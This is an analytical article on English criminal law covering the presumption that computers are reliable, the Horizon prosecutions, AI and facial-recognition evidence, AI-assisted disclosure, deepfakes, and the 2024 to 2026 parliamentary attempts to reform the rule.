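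The defendant instead needs to know the false-match rate on images of similar quality, how many faces the police searched, and how many candidates the search returned. The Society's call for disclosure of a system's "performance" could cover the first. An overall error rate is more useful here than in the subpostmaster's case, because the expected number of false matches depends on that rate and the number of faces searched. The number of faces searched is a fact about the investigation and might not appear in any file on the software.

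In April 2025, Lawal, Paul and colleagues wrote in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that they knew of no UK case in which anyone had challenged the reliability of a police force's probabilistic system as evidence. PROBabLE Futures is a four-year research project on such systems in criminal justice. Their closest example was from Cleveland, Ohio, where police used a facial recognition match to get a search warrant and found what they believed was a murder weapon. The judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which was not enough to justify the search, and excluded what the police had found.

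### Photographs, summaries and statements

The Ministry wanted any reform to include AI and algorithms, according to the Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. A face match therefore counts as "generated" evidence under the Ministry's distinction. But AI also works on material that the Ministry would exclude as merely captured or recorded.

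Some police forces use software to search CCTV footage for objects such as guns or vehicles. Lawal and colleagues would treat the footage as recorded evidence and the software's finding as generated evidence, so a jury that watches the footage would not need proof that the search tool works.

Enhanced photographs are harder to classify, because the same image contains both the recording and the software's changes. If an AI tool sharpens a blurred number plate, it may fill in characters that are typical of number plates but that the camera never captured. The Ministry's list exempts digital photographs without saying whether that includes enhanced ones. Lawal and colleagues offer a better test, which is whether the software has materially transformed the recording. Inventing a missing digit would count as a material transformation, but brightening a dark picture presumably would not. The parties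 could still dispute the many cases in between, and the prosecution would need to keep the original so that the court could compare it with the enhanced version.

An AI summary of a phone's contents fits both of the Ministry's lists. The Ministry would exempt text messages and reports of data extracted from phones, but include automated reports based on what people have entered into devices. Suppose a man texts "can't do Friday" and the summary records that he agreed to meet on Friday. The court can avoid the problem by insisting on the original message, but this works only when somebody knows which message to check, and the summary is meant to save people from reading tens of thousands of them.

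Written statements raise the same difficulty. A police officer may use a language model to draft a report, and the officer's signature makes it look like ordinary human evidence. Lawal and colleagues would require a note disclosing any use of AI. They cite DPP v Khan, an Australian case in which the judge could not tell how much weight to give a character reference that a language model had probably written. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has recommended declarations of AI use in witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The recommendation would not apply to police statements in criminal trials.

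### Three tiers of scrutiny

Lawal and colleagues would match the level of scrutiny to the type of system, based on how complex it is, how much human interpretation its output needs, and whether an independent body regulates it.

| Type of system | Examples | What the prosecution would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and probabilistic | Face recognition, generative AI, risk scores | Sources of training data, error rates for different demographic groups, and peer-reviewed validation |
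| Semi-automated | AI that flags drivers using phones, DNA mixture analysis | That the user followed the manufacturer's protocol; the court would then presume reliability unless the defence rebutted it |
| Rule-based and regulated | Breathalysers, body cameras | That the device was operating to the manufacturer's guidelines, for example with a calibration certificate |

The defence could ask for a reliability hearing before the trial. The judge could require the prosecution to call an expert or produce documents, and the defence could raise specific concerns. For this to work, the system must have kept detailed logs and records of accuracy tests. Lawal and colleagues also want independent auditors to check complex systems, and public funds to pay for defence experts where the evidence is pivotal. If the software is a trade secret, an independent expert could examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

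They also want experts to report the strength of digital evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if one explanation is true than if another is. In the face-matching example, the software always matches the burglar and matches an innocent person once in 10,000 times, so the ratio is 10,000 to 1. The odds against a random person in the database being the burglar were about a million to one. Dividing those odds by the ratio gives about 100 to 1 against, the same answer as before. An expert who gave the ratio without explaining the starting odds could still mislead a jury, so the file also needs to include the number of faces searched.

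The scheme puts DNA mixture analysis in the middle tier, although such analysis can be highly complex and probabilistic, and lawyers would have good reason to dispute classifications like this. Lawal and colleagues concede that the middle tier is "vast and shifting" and would need case-by-case assessment. They are inconsistent about the burden of proof. They want the prosecution to prove reliability beyond reasonable doubt, but suggest that a short certificate would often be enough unless the defence raised specific challenges. That would be fair only if the defence received the records before it had to raise those challenges.

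Still, the proposal is far more useful to a court than the Society's wording. The Society's assurance, regular review and disclosure "across the board" overlap considerably with the audit records. But its summary contains nothing like the reliability hearing, at which a judge could refuse to admit the evidence, and does not say whether face-matching software should have to pass a harder test than a breathalyser. The Society came closer to a graded approach in 2026, though in a consultation about how lawyers prepare documents for civil courts. It told the Civil Justice Council that regulation should take account of "the levels of risk attached to AI use", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*.

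### AI in police disclosure

The government's largest plan for AI in criminal cases concerns disclosure, which involves material that may never reach a jury. On 14 July 2026 the government accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in the barrister Jonathan Fisher's review of disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026).

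Police officers currently write a summary of every file that could be relevant. Under the reforms, software will help them identify, sort and compile the files. PoliceAI, a new national centre with £75 million of government funding, will also pilot tools that write the summaries, with the aim of using them in all forces in 2027. These tools are appealing because an average fraud case now contains more than four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

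Jake Eddison-Cook, a solicitor at Peters & Peters, points out that prosecutors will for the first time have official approval to identify material for disclosure without any human review. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), he asks what a defence team could request, and from whom, if it suspected the software had missed something. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) describes Fisher's proposals as keeping AI "always under human control". Both descriptions can be true only if "control" means supervising the tool rather than reading the documents.

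Suppose that 1,000 of four million documents would help the defence and the software finds 99% of them. That may well be better than tired officers would manage, but it still misses ten documents. If one of them is the error log that the subpostmaster needs, she doesn't get it, just as under the old system, even though nobody has hidden it this time.

Fisher had proposed that prosecutors in Crown Court cases certify that any AI tool was correctly configured and competently operated. This certificate would have resembled the one that section 69 once required, and it would have had the same limitation, since a correctly configured tool can miss documents. But it would have given the defence a named person to question. The government declined, citing concerns from "operational partners" about personal certification, and will rely on assurance within each organisation. It accepted only in principle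 that the defence should be able to propose search terms and see the results.

The Home Office's announcement contains no comment from the Law Society. Solicitors spoke to Fisher at three meetings between December 2023 and March 2024, but the published note, *Law Society and members* (2024), records their personal views and not necessarily the Society's. The Society has come closest to a position in the same reply to the Civil Justice Council, where it called for the Ministry of Justice to review AI across the whole justice system. Today's Family Lawyer reported the call in *Law Society calls for public consultation on use of AI in courts*.

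### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image or recording that somebody passes off as real. The dispute is over where the file came from, whereas with a face match everybody agrees that the software produced the result and the dispute is over whether to believe it. The program that made a deepfake may have worked perfectly, so presuming that computers work neither helps nor harms the person the deepfake shows.

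The Ministry's plan would not deal with deepfakes, because it exempts photographs and video. Lawal and colleagues support that exemption because they think the concern with a recording is whether somebody has altered the file or tampered with the device, which the existing rules on authenticity cover. If the prosecution had a video of the subpostmaster taking £5,000 from the safe, she would want the original file, the camera, and the names of everyone who had handled the recording. Error rates would not help her. The Society's summary of its response covers AI outputs as evidence but does not mention deepfakes.

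Both problems arise when somebody uses software to detect a fake, because the detector's result is itself probabilistic. If one in 1,000 videos shown in court were fake, and a detector caught every fake but also wrongly flagged one genuine video in 100, it would flag about ten genuine videos for every fake. A defendant who relied on the flag alone to discredit the prosecution's video would be wrong about ten times in eleven, as would a prosecutor who relied on it to discredit a video supporting an alibi.

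## Attempts to change the rule in Parliament, 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the presumption through three Bills. None of the changes became law, but the last attempt led to draft rules of criminal procedure. During that attempt, a peer read out part of the Law Society's full response to the Ministry of Justice, which is clearer about the presumption than the Society's summary.

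### The data Bills

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology, led the first two attempts. In April 2024, during debate on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the Conservative minister Viscount Camrose replied that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could hinder prosecutors. That Bill fell when the general election was called. In December 2024 Kidron and her supporters tried again with the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Labour minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch objected that the change would affect "evidence presented in every type of court proceeding" and might cause delays. The Bill became law in 2025 without changing the presumption.

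Kidron later quoted both answers in a debate to show that governments of both parties had given the same reason for doing nothing (transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

Her amendments covered civil as well as criminal courts, and Jones objected to that breadth. A month later, the Ministry opened its call for evidence and limited it to criminal cases. That April, the Society asked for safeguards in civil cases, which the government had only just left out of the call.

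### Amendment 61

The third attempt was Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, which the Lords debated in committee on 11 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed it with Kidron and two long-standing campaigners for the subpostmasters, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Beamish. As printed in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, the amendment had only two provisions, one to reinstate section 69 and one to repeal the section of the 1999 Act that had abolished it.

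The amendment would have required less than its explanatory note suggested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, the note said that prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. But section 69 required only that the computer had been operating properly, and very little evidence could be enough, since the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. The section also applied to defendants who wanted to rely on a computer record, but the note did not mention them.

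Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases. Arbuthnot said that bugs are inevitable, so the law was presuming something everyone knew to be untrue. He added that any defence lawyer could now point to Horizon to show that the presumption was wrong. That argument might well impress a jury, but faults in Horizon are not evidence that a different computer failed, so a judge would not have to treat the presumption as rebutted.

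The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament in favour of the amendment. In its summary, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), it described the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon scandal and said that AI and deepfakes made it more important. The first point is stronger, since the presumption has little bearing on deepfakes.

The examples in Beamish's speech raise a difficulty for the amendment. He described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, and who had received the letter overturning her conviction only days before the debate. He also spoke of June Tooby, who had used Capture, the Post Office's accounting software before Horizon. She told a judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but he dismissed the idea without considering it.

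Section 69 was in force until April 2000. If Beamish had the date right, it was the law when the Northumberland postmistress was prosecuted, but it did not protect her. It would also have been the law for most criminal cases based on Capture. These cases are good evidence that courts trusted computers too readily, but they suggest that restoring the old section would not be enough to prevent similar ones.

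### The Law Society's words in the Lords

Lord Russell of Liverpool, another independent peer, had looked up the Society's response while preparing for the debate. He read out a passage saying that because systems are increasingly complex, "computers should not be assumed to be operating correctly". The Society wanted correct operation to be "evidenced and demonstrated" through assurance, regular review and disclosure of the technical standards that a system follows.

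This answers part of a question the Society's summary left open. Someone who thinks courts should not assume that computers are working correctly cannot also want to keep the presumption as it is. The passage is much stronger than the remark that computers are not flawless, which even a prosecutor could accept.

It is less clear what the Society would replace the presumption with. "Evidenced and demonstrated" suggests that the party relying on the computer should have to show that it is reliable, as under section 69. But Russell's extract does not say whether this would be necessary in every case or only after a challenge, or whether the judge should exclude the evidence if the party fails to show this. The reference to disclosing technical standards is also narrow, because a subpostmaster could learn which standards Fujitsu had followed in building Horizon without seeing the system's error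 log. The Society's summary also asked for disclosure of how systems perform, which would be more useful to her.

Russell's second extract was about AI. The Society wanted "an additional layer of certification" against internationally recognised standards, especially for tools developed abroad, and asked whether such tools could be made to comply with domestic rules. This is more specific than its general advice to treat AI outputs carefully. However, a defendant identified by facial recognition software would still not learn from certification how many faces the police had searched to find the match.

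Arbuthnot then asked the minister, Baroness Levitt, whether the Society's system of assurance might offer a way forward. She replied that this was "exactly what the Government are evaluating", but that they were also considering other ideas and she could say no more that day.

### Would section 69 catch text messages?

Levitt, a former judge and prosecutor, accepted that the presumption could put an enormous obstacle in a defendant's way, but she objected to the breadth of the amendment. She said that criminal courts now receive text messages, emails, social media posts, vehicle licensing records, GP records and criminal records every day, and that a rule covering all of them could "bring the criminal courts to a standstill".

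She was right about the wording, because section 69 applied to statements in documents produced by a computer, and a phone is a computer. A printout of messages would therefore need proof that the phone had been operating properly. If the police had taken the phone from a suspect, the suspect might be the person best placed to give that proof. The Post Office complained in 1995 of much the same problem with subpostmasters.

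It is unclear whether the courts would come to a standstill, and Levitt gave no estimate of the extra work. They worked under section 69 for years, and a short certificate or one ordinary witness was often enough to satisfy it. But they handled far less digital material then, and even a short certificate becomes a burden when a case contains thousands of messages.

Kidron had tried to answer this objection earlier in the debate, because previous ministers had also raised it. She argued that if computer evidence is everywhere, that is all the more reason not to leave it "above the law". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem is too big to address, but it does not reduce the number of certificates. A more practical reply came in March, when Arbuthnot described a letter from Levitt about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany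 requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

The comparison is encouraging but inexact. Proof that nobody has altered a file rules out tampering, but an unaltered Horizon printout could still contain a false balance. Of the three requirements, the German one, as Arbuthnot described it, is closest to the Law Society's idea of assurance.

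Levitt suggested a narrower rule that would leave out routine uses of computers and apply where a conviction rests "solely or mainly" on computer evidence. It would protect the subpostmaster accused of taking £5,000, because the case against her is little more than the £45,000 shown on the screen. But the test does not fit well with the Ministry's plan to exempt recorded evidence and breathalysers. A harassment conviction may rest mainly on text messages, and a drink-driving conviction often rests mainly on a breathalyser reading. The rule would cover both as the main evidence but exclude them as routine evidence, so Parliament would have to say which takes priority.

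Beamish accused the government of hiding behind consultation. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, pointed out that civil courts had dealt quickly with lawyers citing cases invented by AI, and asked why this was taking so long. Levitt said the delay was a question of "bandwidth", given how much other legislation was going through. Lord Sandhurst, for the Conservatives, predicted that the Lords would pass the amendment at the next stage if the government had not found a solution by then. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment but said she expected something in its place.

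### Amendment 21

She returned on 10 March 2026 with a new version, and Thomas had added his name. The text is in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Amendment 21 would have abolished the presumption outright. A court could admit evidence from a computerised device or system in three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it; or
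- the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable.

Rules of court would have to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, and would list what judges should consider in deciding how reliable it was and how much weight to give it.

This draft deals with most of the objection about text messages. Usually nobody disputes that a phone displayed the words somebody typed, so the messages are admissible without a certificate. If a defendant claims that a phone produced a message that nobody typed, the judge can consider whether the challenge is reasonable.

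In the £5,000 case, the subpostmaster would challenge the balance, saying that the money was never there. If the judge thought the challenge reasonable, the prosecution would have to satisfy the court that Horizon's figure was reliable, and if it could not, the jury would not see the figure. The subpostmaster would not have to find a fault first, which is a large improvement on the present rule. But much would depend on what the judge considered a reasonable challenge. The judge who dismissed June Tooby might have decided that nobody could reasonably doubt the Post Office's computer, and so admitted the figure. The amendment would not help a subpostmaster who did not think to challenge the balance, or whose lawyer advised her to plead guilty.

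Of the Law Society's requests, Amendment 21 came closest to meeting the one in the passage Russell read out, because it would have removed the assumption that computers work. Judges could have considered assurance and regular review, but the amendment did not require either. It also did not require disclosure, which the Society wanted "across the board". Its definition of computer evidence was very broad and did not come from a panel of experts. The amendment referred only to "proceedings", which could be read to include civil cases.

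### The promise of new procedure rules

Before the debate, Levitt had met the amendment's supporters and persuaded them to try a different approach. Arbuthnot said their meeting had left him with the impression that she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. These rules govern how criminal cases are run, including notices, deadlines and applications. A committee of judges, lawyers and others writes them, so they do not need an Act of Parliament.

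Arbuthnot was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but he asked for further meetings, perhaps including the barrister Sam Stein KC, and for rules that covered the admissibility of computer evidence as well as hearsay. Later in the speech, also in Parallel Parliament, he asked her to follow up with the separate rules for civil courts. He regretted that the plan left in place "the absurdity" of presuming that computers are reliable.

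Kidron called the plan a "quick fix". She asked how somebody harmed by a glitch could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence, and called for more careful work on the presumption itself later. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, went further and said the need to remove the presumption was now clear.

Levitt told the House that the amendment was "extremely important" and credited the campaigners with the steps being taken that day, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Chakrabarti's closing speech suggests that the peers thought they had obtained new rules and an invitation to stay involved in drafting them. She also mentioned guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, though she may have been referring to a second amendment in the same debate, about the use of rap music as evidence.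 She trusted Levitt "to keep going with this" and withdrew Amendment 21 without a vote.

With Conservative support she might have won a vote. But the Commons could then have removed the clause, as it rejected other changes the Lords made to the Bill that spring, and the peers might also have lost the minister's cooperation. As a result of the bargain, the Bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without requiring anyone to complete the work.

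### What the draft rules can do

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the matter on 1 May 2026. Its guests included Professor David Ormerod, who as a lecturer in 1995 had raised what the Law Commission considered the most serious objection to the presumption. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They then approved draft amendments, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debates.

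The minutes do not set out the draft, but according to its title, the rules were to deal with hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, and to promote compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 lets courts admit business records on certain conditions, including that the information came from somebody who could be expected to know about it. Under section 129, if a machine's output depends on information from a person, the court cannot admit the output unless somebody proves that the information was accurate.

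Both sections are about what people put into a computer. If the subpostmaster correctly enters one delivery of £5,000 and the system counts it twice, the prosecution could satisfy section 129 by proving that what she typed was accurate, even though the balance would be wrong. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated.

Rules of this kind could still be useful. They might require a prosecutor to separate what staff entered from what the software calculated, and to explain this to the defence before trial. A defence solicitor would then know which questions to ask about the calculation. But the rules would need some sanction for breaches. At the same meeting, members heard that a working group had been considering how far criminal courts could fairly penalise people who break procedural rules.

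The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its agreement that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a question for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so the same reasoning suggests that only Parliament or the higher courts could abolish it. This makes Arbuthnot's request for rules on admissibility hard to meet. The committee also cannot help with civil cases, because it deals only with criminal procedure.

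### The position by December 2026

The next set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not include the promised change. The amendments, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not alter Part 20, which covers hearsay and is the natural place for rules about sections 117 and 129. The committee had further meetings scheduled for 24 July and 2 October. It is unclear whether the committee has since made the computer rules, or what the peers said when ministers consulted them.

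The Ministry's own review has been slow. In December 2025, eight months after the call closed, its page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* still had no summary of the responses. In February, Levitt said that officials were evaluating the responses. The trade publication GRIP reported that another minister, Lord Stockwood, had said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", a phrase that leaves the outcome unclear.

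The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which the government introduced in 2026, also changes the law of evidence. The parts that Law Commissioner Penney Lewis described to MPs concern evidential thresholds and special measures for witnesses, and some come from a project on sexual offences (Lewis, 2026, *Evidence to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee*). They do not address faulty computers. The Bill could still affect how a reform like Amendment 21 would work, because it provides for some trials without a jury. In such a trial, the judge who excluded a computer's figure as unreliable might also have to decide the verdict, and would have to disregard the £45,000.
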